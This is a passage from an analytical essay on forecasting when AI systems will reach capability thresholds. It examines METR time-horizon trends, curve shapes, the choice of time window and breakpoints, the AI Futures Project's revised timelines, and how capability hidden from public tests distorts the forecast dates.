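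The result depends heavily on how the fit weights errors. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-second horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon, and the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, but only the S-curve had been fitted to minimise that error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

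Their second model explains why growth might have looked exponential until now. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI system's base ability and one for reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The base-ability curve bent in November 2024, and the model predicts that the reasoning curve will bend on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced bends grows roughly exponentially until the last bend and then levels off. On this account, the trend stayed steady because new techniques arrived as old ones ran out, and it will end if there are no further breakthroughs. The predicted curve stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast.

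Later scores contradict the single S-curve. The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but this kind of curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes in February 2025, and METR's trends put the frontier at 70 to 90 minutes by early June, which implies a ceiling of roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, had a horizon of nearly five hours on the older suite. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with 12 hours, and the lowest estimate from METR's reanalyses was still above five hours.

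The two-part model is harder to reject because it predicted continued growth until mid-2026. At its bend in June 2026, the model still matched METR's seven-month trend, which gives about four hours. Its reasoning component can at most double after that, so the model seems to level off at around eight hours. Opus 4.6 is above that level on METR's main estimate but below it after some corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol is above it even on METR's lowest figure, 11.3 hours. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is much higher, though it comes from a new suite and a second-hand account. Together, the scores suggest that the plateau did not come when the model predicted.

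*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay replying to the paper, groups it with other premature forecasts that a trend would bend. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about solar installations year after year. The essay accepts that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but this cannot change a threshold forecast until someone estimates where the bend will be and what will cause it. The airspeed record shows what such an estimate would require. Propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, and an engineer who knew the limits of ramjets could have predicted that the record would stall at about 3,500 km/h unless someone paid for a new technology.

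The essay recommends Lindy's law for trends whose causes nobody understands well. The law says that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. In the essay's version, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the trend has lasted seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

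The worked example assumes the trend will hold for another 1.8 years after November 2025. Under the same rule, a trend that began in early 2019 has a 79% chance of lasting that long. But the 130.8-day doubling time comes from models released since 2023, and if the trend at that pace began only then, the chance is 62%. The rule's result therefore depends on the forecaster's judgment about when the trend began.

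### Whether the data can settle the shape

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, compares the shapes directly. Like Fithian's fuller model, it estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. It models ability over time with four alternative curves: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which can both bend upwards; and an S-curve.

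All four curves fitted METR's January data about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out results were too similar to help choose between them. Their forecasts differed widely. The straight line reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. The power law reached them in January 2028 and June 2030, and the quadratic in November 2027 and December 2029. The S-curve almost never reached either threshold. The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about that date.

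In the comments, a member of the METR team suggested that data going back to 2019 would favour the straight line or a power law with a slight upward bend. The author refitted all four curves to the combined data and found their scores even closer together than before, although the older models added a kink that no smooth curve fitted well. The author warns that all the date ranges are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

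The straight-line version had the same 4.3-month doubling time as the worked example but crossed the one-month threshold a year later. A year at that pace is 2.8 doublings, so by the date formula, the ratio of threshold to starting horizon must be about seven times larger in the straight-line version. Counting a month as 30 days of 24 hours instead of 167 working hours would explain a factor of 4.3, or about nine months of the difference.

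The same reanalysis illustrates how an error in level behaves. For 80% success, the author calculated one horizon for tasks of average difficulty and another, roughly ten times shorter, for a random task of a given length. Switching from the first to the second delayed the straight-line date by 20 months for the one-month threshold and by the same 20 months for the 125-year threshold. (The size of the gap is disputed. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.)

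If the curve shapes fit the horizon data equally well, choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how fast compute is growing or how much AI is speeding up research. Reporting the date under several shapes is more honest than giving only one curve's statistical interval, which omits the possibility that the curve is wrong.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. *Timelines Forecast* (2025), written to accompany the group's AI 2027 scenario, gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder under Eli Lifland's time-horizon model. A revision a month later moved the median to 2029, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2052. The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to research.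 Lifland's settings produced a date of late 2030, but his own median was mid-2032 because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two "huge weaknesses" of extrapolating time horizons: nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far growth will outpace an exponential. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The method estimates how long the extra speed from AI takes to double. For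 example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5.

On 10 November 2026 the group published much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update focuses on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's previous median was about 2030. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Because a superhuman AI researcher could do all the coding, these forecasts also imply an automated coder by 2027.

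Lifland and colleagues' main reason is METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

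They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's self-reported speedup | mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
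| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the model unchanged and discards every simulated future that does not match METR's estimate. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, moves the predicted dates later because it implies slower growth than most of the remaining runs had. Discarding runs this way is a reasonable use of new evidence if the model is sound. But when an observation had less than a 4% chance under the model, the model itself may be wrong, and the remaining runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

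The agreement among the six methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several depend on METR's estimate for a single company and the self-reported speedups may be too high. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, most of the surprise would disappear. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the METR report, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge whether the acceleration can continue. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) Although thezvi accepts that progress has accelerated, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

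## Choosing the time window

The worked example predicted a one-month horizon in September 2027, using a doubling time estimated from models released since 2023. METR's January 2026 table also gives doubling times for windows starting in 2019 and 2024. The table below applies the same formula to all three, again starting from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on 24 November 2025.

| Models used in the fit | Doubling time | One month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
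|---|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 |
| Released since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| Released since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| METR's November 2026 results, as reported | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | May 2027 | June 2028 |

The last row is only a rough comparison because it applies a doubling time from a new task suite to the older starting point. That doubling time is 3.6 months, the figure reported for the results Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026.

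METR's three January windows give dates for the one-month horizon that range from February 2027 to July 2028, a spread of almost 18 months. The statistical interval for the 2023 window spanned less than nine months, because it leaves out uncertainty about which window to use. The longest doubling time in METR's table is 2.2 times the shortest. Varying the human timings made a much smaller difference, less than 10%, in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

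The choice of task suite affects the doubling time more over short windows than long ones. For models since 2019, the doubling time was 195.8 days on METR's older suite and almost the same on the new one, partly because METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and both fits use the same old values for them. The new suite shortened the doubling time from 165.3 days to 130.8 for models since 2023, and from 108.9 days to 88.6 for models since 2024. With the starting horizon held at 320 minutes, this moves the projected date for a one-month horizon from February 2028 to September 2027 using models since 2023, and from May 2027 to February 2027 using models since 2024.

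METR attributes the difference to changes at both ends of the trend line. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

### What a long window averages together

Developers have changed how they build models since 2019. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and for several years developers improved such models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. In 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers began adding large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

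METR's time horizons grew faster after GPT-4 than before it. They doubled 6.7 times in the 49 months between GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) and GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023), or once every 222 days. They doubled another 6.5 times in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, or once every 151 days. A single line through the whole period gives a rate between those two. That rate is a sensible guide if the coming years will also mix fast and slow periods, but it is too slow if the change in methods raised the rate for good.

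*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, applies the long window to Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours at the start of 2026. At the 2019–2025 growth rate, that horizon would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month of making her own forecasts for software engineering, the author thought they were much too conservative. In the January table, a horizon of 320 minutes grows to 22 hours by the end of 2026 under the 2019 window and to 124 hours under the 2024 window. That gap is large enough that new results should favour one window over the other within about a year, provided the suite has tasks long enough to measure the difference.

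Short windows also give more weight to the easy stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, because the models of 2023 and 2024 were crossing it. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had one of about five. By December 2024, according to Lee, o1 had a horizon of 40 minutes. The easy stretch accounts for 3.1 of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 and 2.6 of the 6.0 between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, but only 3.9 of the 13.2 in the window since 2019.

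Some of the speed measured in the two shorter windows may therefore come from the scale. Starting the window with o1 would avoid the easy stretch but leave less than a year of data before Opus 4.5.

### Noise in a short window

A standard formula shows how quickly a fitted slope becomes unreliable as the window shrinks. Suppose *n* models are spread evenly over a window of length *T*, and each lies above or below the true line by a typical amount *s*, measured in doublings. The standard error of the slope is then roughly

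√12 × *s* / (*T* × √*n*).

Shortening the window increases the error because it reduces both *T* and the number of models. If models come out at a steady pace, halving the window multiplies the error by about 2.8.

For example, METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The next table shows the doubling times given by straight lines from three earlier models to Opus 4.5, using the low, central and high values in that interval.

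| Line to Opus 4.5 from | At 170 minutes | At 320 minutes | At 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 201 days | 187 days | 172 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 176 days | 151 days | 128 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 182 days | 113 days | 76 days |

The error in one model's score can more than double the estimated doubling time over a nine-month window, but changes it by less than a fifth over nearly seven years. A proper fit is less sensitive to this error because it also uses the models in between, and because models that attempt the same tasks share some of their errors. Even so, METR's table gives no uncertainty interval for the window since 2024, where forecasters most need one.

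With so few points, the estimated doubling time depends heavily on which models start and end the window. On METR's older suite, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) to 173 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max (19 November 2025). That is a doubling time of 247 days, which looks like a clear slowdown. Extending the window by five days to include Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite, cuts the doubling time to 137 days.

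A few months later, the chart seemed to show progress accelerating instead. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But the interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, and Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

### Where the break goes

An analyst who thinks the rate has changed can keep the old data and fit two lines that meet at a breakpoint. The forecast then uses the slope after the break, so it depends heavily on where the analyst places the break.

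Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026, shows how much the choice of time window matters. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, built from public and internal benchmarks. Its models had followed a fairly steady line on that index until Mythos Preview rose above it. Anthropic calculated the slopes before and after the break, placing the break at different models.

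| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break later more than doubles the slope after it, because the second line no longer includes ten weeks of ordinary progress and covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The slope before the break hardly changes, because that line is fitted to many models. Both rows use the same scores, and one new model produces nearly all of the effect.

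At the pace of METR's 2024 window, the five doublings from Opus 4.5 to a one-month time horizon take about 14 months. If time horizons sped up by the same ratios, those doublings would take under eight months with the first ratio and less than three and a half with the second.

Over such a short period, even the date assigned to a model can introduce error. On Anthropic's graph, Mythos Preview is roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which is about six months of progress at the old rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay written soon after the announcement, Benjamin Todd points out that the two-month gap between the models becomes three months if a full release would have taken another month. That assumption lowers the rate between the two models from about 48 points a year to 32. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview, and its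 score was back on the old trend. The company wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

The trend also depends on which developers' models are included in the fit. Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, although on Anthropic's index it looked like six months of progress in two. A reader of his essay replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which one analyst had converted to Epoch's scale. If so, the results differ because Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but in line with the best models from all companies, since Anthropic had been behind. Naam also thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. A forecast of when the first system from any developer will cross a threshold should use the best models from all developers, because a company that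 is catching up doesn't advance the frontier until it overtakes the leader.

METR's investigation of Anthropic used a trend break in October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since the break as before it, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview. Data from unreleased models helped to distinguish a sustained speed-up from such a jump.

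The ratio also depends on the slope before the break, so "twice as fast" means little unless the reader knows the comparison period. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI places a break in its index in April 2024 and finds that the best score rose nearly twice as fast afterwards. METR's slow period is therefore almost the same year and a half that Epoch found to be fast. Both findings can be right, because Epoch tracks the best model from any company and METR studied only one company.

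Estimates for hacking have changed in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, first estimated that time horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every eight months. It later shortened that to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. For a threshold five doublings away, the first revision alone moves the date from 40 months ahead to less than 24. A forecaster who had kept to the original window would have predicted too late a date both times. But the shortest window is not always best, since the November 2025 slowdown in METR's data disappeared within five days.

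Analysts usually find a break in a trend by looking at the data, which makes the break seem more certain than it is. If they try every possible position and report the one with the largest change, they will find some change even in a steady trend with random noise. A statistical interval calculated for that position is too narrow because it doesn't account for the search.

### One-off gain or lasting rate

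A short window is useful for forecasting only if the rate of progress within it continues. Much of the debate is about whether reinforcement learning gave developers a large one-time gain, or whether the faster pace will last.

How much this matters depends on how far away the threshold is. The next table assumes that horizons double every 88.6 days from Opus 4.5 onwards, and that the doubling time then returns to its long-run value of 196.5 days at various dates.

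| Return to the slower rate | One month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | February 2027 | December 2027 |
| End of 2026 | March 2027 | February 2029 |
| End of June 2026 | November 2027 | October 2029 |
| November 2025 | July 2028 | July 2030 |

A slowdown at the end of 2026 delays the one-month horizon by less than two months, because most of the growth needed to reach it has already happened by then, but it delays the one-year horizon by 14 months. Forecasting a distant threshold therefore requires resolving more of the dispute than forecasting a near one.

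The argument for a one-off gain is that reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute. If it starts at 1%, a developer can multiply it by 100 while only doubling the total. After that, it makes up half the total and can grow only about as fast as training compute as a whole, which has historically risen three- to fourfold a year. On this view, developers made several tenfold increases in 2024 and 2025 that added relatively little to total compute, and the old pace should return once such increases are no longer possible. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than otherwise. They would stay two years ahead of the old trend, but their long-run growth rate would not change. Toby Ord makes a related argument about the computing power that models use while answering. If longer computation per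 task has driven most of the recent gains, rising costs should also slow them.

The kinds of task that improved fit this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, on which models work without external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at this kind of work, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even if the fast rate on METR's automatically scored tasks lasts,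 it may therefore be a poor guide to when AI systems will reach a threshold that requires this kind of judgement.

The timing fits less well, because the break Epoch dates to April 2024 came months before OpenAI released o1. Either the date is imprecise, which is likely with so few models around it, or something else had already raised the rate.

Todd considers four explanations for Mythos Preview's jump. It might be a fluke or a case of catching up. Anthropic might have increased its training compute unusually sharply, since the model costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. AI might be learning general skills of planning and correcting errors, which would help with tasks of any length. Or AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. The faster progress would continue only under the last two explanations. Todd finds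 the first two most plausible but cannot rule out any of the four.

A reader objected to the idea of general skills because a junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks does not automatically become as good as a senior colleague at planning a project that lasts years. If long tasks require abilities that short ones never use, success on short tasks is weak evidence that growth will continue at the same pace.

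Todd also explains why AI assistance was probably too weak to have produced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had reported that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive and Mythos Preview about four times. Todd considered such reports inflated and preferred an estimate of 1.6 times from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because research also needs computing power, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

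Todd proposed checking Mythos Preview's time horizon at 80% success on METR's chart, and expected about six hours if the jump on Anthropic's index was real. Naam later put the figure at four hours, which is less than Todd expected but still about four times the one hour given for Opus 4.6, or two doublings in two months. It also weakens an earlier argument for the one-off view, that 80% horizons had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to their old slope. However, the four-hour figure is only one model's score, and it comes from near the top of the suite.

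By November 2026, METR had attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, so the case that the faster rate would last no longer depended on reinforcement learning. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has continued for so long. This is compatible with Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, because human research could have caused the first jump and AI assistance could have sustained the pace afterwards. If so, a slope fitted across both periods combines a one-time gain with one that may grow.

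Sources disagree about how much spending contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. If spending is the main cause, the fast rate will last only as long as budgets can keep rising. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's account of the cause because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found useful. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about obstacles several times during the investigation.

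Even on the one-off view, another fast period is possible. The gains of 2024 and 2025 came without faster growth in compute, so developers had found a more efficient way to raise ability, and they may find another. If they do so at irregular intervals, the long window's average is a reasonable forecast for distant dates, since it includes both slow and fast years.

The expected return to a seven-month doubling time has not yet happened. The 3.6 months reported in November 2026 is much closer to the doubling time from METR's 2024 window, though the comparison is uncertain because the suite changed. This supports giving the faster rates more weight for thresholds likely to be reached in 2027. It is much weaker evidence about 2029, because the fast rate would have to continue through several more years of rising costs.

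### Setting the window before the result

A forecaster should choose the window before calculating the date and, where possible, before seeing the newest scores. A few lines recording the first model to include, the suite and the rule for adding new models can prevent a surprising release from changing the method. If the forecaster later changes the window, publishing the old and new dates side by side shows how much of the shift in the forecast comes from the new window.

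A forecaster who puts a break in the trend needs a reason that does not come from the scores. The introduction of large-scale reinforcement learning qualifies, because developers would have known about it even if nobody had measured a time horizon. The first of January 2024 is only a convenient date. The reason should also imply something about how long the new rate will last. A forecaster who attributes the fast period to cheap increases in reinforcement learning should not extend that rate for five years without saying what will replace them. A quick check is to move the break by one model in each direction. If the slope changes as much as it did for Mythos Preview, the data do not support a precise rate.

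Reporting the date under several windows and giving each a weight is also useful. A forecaster who gives the 2023 window a weight of 50% and the 2019 and 2024 windows 25% each would average METR's three dates to early October 2027. Someone more convinced that the recent pace will last might give the 2024 window 50%, the 2023 window 40% and the 2019 window 10%, which moves the average to late June 2027. The weights are judgements, but publishing them lets readers who disagree substitute their own and quickly recalculate the date.

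The range should be reported along with the average. The first set of weights gives a one-in-four chance of a date around February 2027 and the same chance of one around July 2028, before counting the uncertainty within each window. Someone who has to prepare safeguards may care more about the early date than about the average. Agreement between the windows would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they all include the newest models, so an error in Opus 4.5's score would shift every line in the same direction.

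The weights can differ by threshold. For a one-month horizon, recent models deserve more weight, since most of the remaining doublings will probably come from methods already in use. For a horizon of a working year or longer, the forecaster has more reason to include the slower years, because there is more time for current methods to stop producing gains.

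## How a changing masking factor shifts the date

Whichever window a forecaster chooses, the fitted slope measures how fast test scores rose. If the amount of hidden ability changed over that period, ability itself rose at a different rate. A simplified model gives the size of the resulting error. It was devised for this purpose and is not an established forecasting method.

The model counts everything in doublings of the time horizon. Underlying capability is *U*, measured capability is *M*, and the mask *K* is the combined effect of all the masking factors:

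*M*(*t*) = *U*(*t*) − *K*(*t*).

A mask of one doubling means that the best existing system could handle tasks twice as long as the public record suggests. Suppose underlying capability grows by *g* doublings a year, while the mask starts at *K*₀ and changes by *c* doublings a year. A positive *c* means that the mask is growing, and a negative *c* means that it is shrinking. Measured capability is then

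*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ + (*g* − *c*)*t*.

If the mask is constant, *c* is zero and the measured line runs parallel to the underlying line, *K*₀ doublings lower, so it reaches every level *K*₀/*g* years late. If the mask changes, the measured line has the wrong slope, and the error in the date grows with the distance to the threshold.

### A worked example

If the threshold is *D* doublings above the current measured level, underlying capability reaches it after (*D* − *K*₀)/*g* years. Extending the measured line gives *D*/(*g* − *c*) years.

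In this example, underlying capability doubles three times a year, the threshold is five doublings above the measured level, and the mask hides one doubling. These sizes are realistic, since METR's 2023 window gives 2.8 doublings a year and Claude Opus 4.5 was about five doublings short of a one-month horizon. Underlying capability is four doublings below the threshold, so it crosses in 16 months, however the mask changes.

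| Mask | Measured growth per year | Forecast from the measured line | Actual crossing by the measured series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 doublings | 20 months | 20 months |
| Growing by 1 doubling a year | 2 doublings | 30 months | 30 months |
| Shrinking by 1 doubling a year | 4 doublings | 15 months | 16 months |

With the shrinking mask, the forecast of 15 months is too early even for the underlying crossing. The mask disappears after 12 months, when the measured series has risen by four doublings. Measured and underlying capability are the same from then on, so the last doubling takes four months instead of three, and both cross the threshold at 16 months.

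Measured capability therefore grows faster than true capability while the mask is lifting, and slower while the mask is growing. In the example, the true doubling time is always four months, but the measured one is three months when the mask lifts and six when it grows. A mask that changes by one doubling a year would also account for most of the difference between METR's 2023 and 2024 windows. But a lifting mask can add only as many doublings as it was hiding. To raise measured growth by one doubling a year for two years, it would have to hide a factor of four at the start.

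Correcting only the starting level still leaves the forecast wrong. A forecaster who knows that the mask hides one doubling might add that doubling to the latest score but keep the measured slope. The forecast would then be 24 months with the growing mask and 12 months with the shrinking one, while the true figure is 16 months.

Some forecasts express the mask as a delay in months. AI 2027's timelines forecast used a median gap of 1.2 months between companies' internal models and their public ones, with an 80% interval from one week to six months. At the forecast's median doubling time of 4.5 months, that gap is about a quarter of a doubling. A fixed delay hides a constant number of doublings only while growth is steady. If underlying growth rose from three doublings a year to six, a four-month delay would hide two doublings instead of one.

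### Why the measured series is not enough

The measured slope is *g* − *c*, so many combinations of underlying growth and masking could produce the same measured trend. In every row of the next table, the measured series initially rises by four doublings a year, the mask starts at one doubling, and the threshold is again five doublings away.

| Underlying growth per year | Change in the mask per year | Underlying crossing | Measured crossing |
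|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | None | 12 months | 15 months |
| 3 doublings | Shrinks by 1 doubling | 16 months | 16 months |
| 2 doublings | Shrinks by 2 doublings | 24 months | 24 months |

The scores so far are identical in these rows, so no statistical method can use them to distinguish the rows. More frequent or more precise measurements of the same kind would not help. The scores will differ only when a mask runs out, after six months in the last row and twelve in the middle one.

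Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low because tests understated the older models, part of the measured acceleration occurred because masking had decreased. Under the second explanation, other companies' inflated scores would have affected the comparison.

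Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that holds for Anthropic's version of the index, the company's old pace of 15.5 points a year was about three doublings a year. Five more doublings would take about ten months at 1.9 times that pace and about fourteen at 1.4 times. For a decline in masking to explain the whole difference between those two paces, tests in October 2025 would have had to understate the time horizons of Anthropic's models by a factor of about three.

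### Measurements that can separate the two

A forecaster needs either a second measurement of the same system under a different masking factor or a direct measurement of the hidden capability. Costa describes a score as the joint product of a model's ability, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent set-up, the computing budget and the scoring procedure, so the score can change even when the model stays the same.

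Scores from unreleased models remove the part of the mask that comes from withholding models. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 1.7, so the difference could be noise. If it is real, the public series was understating the growth rate as well as the level. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the internal scores still fitted a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Internal scores can therefore rule out a jump with no change in growth rate, but they don't settle what the new rate is.

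Outsiders seldom get such scores. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who acknowledged that outside observers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the companies. Even evaluators with access can find the evidence ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

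**Retesting old models with new methods** measures how much of an apparent gain came from better testing. Suppose testers measured a two-hour horizon for one model last year and a 32-hour horizon for its successor today, a gain of four doublings. If the old model reaches four hours when retested with today's tools and prompts, one of those doublings came from better testing and three from the better model. The mask has shrunk, as in the worked example, and the retest recovers the true growth rate.

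The effect can be large, because models that fail a bare test often succeed with tools and better prompting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) attributes this finding to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. But testers cannot retest a model that its developer has withdrawn. One remedy Costa lists is periodically retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. Their weights never change, so any trend in the panel's scores must come from changes in the testing. The panel might miss testing improvements that help only stronger models.

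**Tests at several computing budgets** can reveal a growing mask. Suppose two successive models have horizons of two and eight hours on a small budget, and four and 32 hours on a large one. The horizon has doubled twice on the small budget and three times on the large one, so the mask on the small-budget test has grown from one doubling to two. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design at the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three successive models from each of two companies with the same tools, prompts and budgets, and concluded that fixed-budget tests can increasingly understate what newer models can do. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the comparison gives only a minimum size for the mask. Most benchmarks report percentages, so the forecaster must convert the scores into doublings before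 using them in the forecast.

### Pauses in training and delays in release

A pause in training slows the underlying growth in capability, while a delay in release only increases the masking factor. AI 2027's forecast treated the two separately. It included the gap between internal and public models in its calculation and assumed that no government or company would deliberately slow development. The distinction has since come to matter more in practice, because the Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown.

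In the worked example with a constant mask, suppose developers stop all training for six months and then resume at the old pace. The underlying crossing moves from 16 months to 22, and the measured crossing from 20 to 26. If they keep training but release nothing for six months, the underlying crossing stays at 16 months, but the mask grows from 1 doubling to 2.5 during those six months.

A six-month pause in progress and a six-month hold on releases both keep the public record flat while they last. After a pause, the series climbs again from where it stopped and stays six months behind its old line. After a hold, if the developers publish their best models, the series jumps by 1.5 doublings and returns to that line. Such a jump is evidence of a mask, but it comes too late to help anyone who needed the estimate during the hold. There may also be no jump, if developers release every later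 model six months late.

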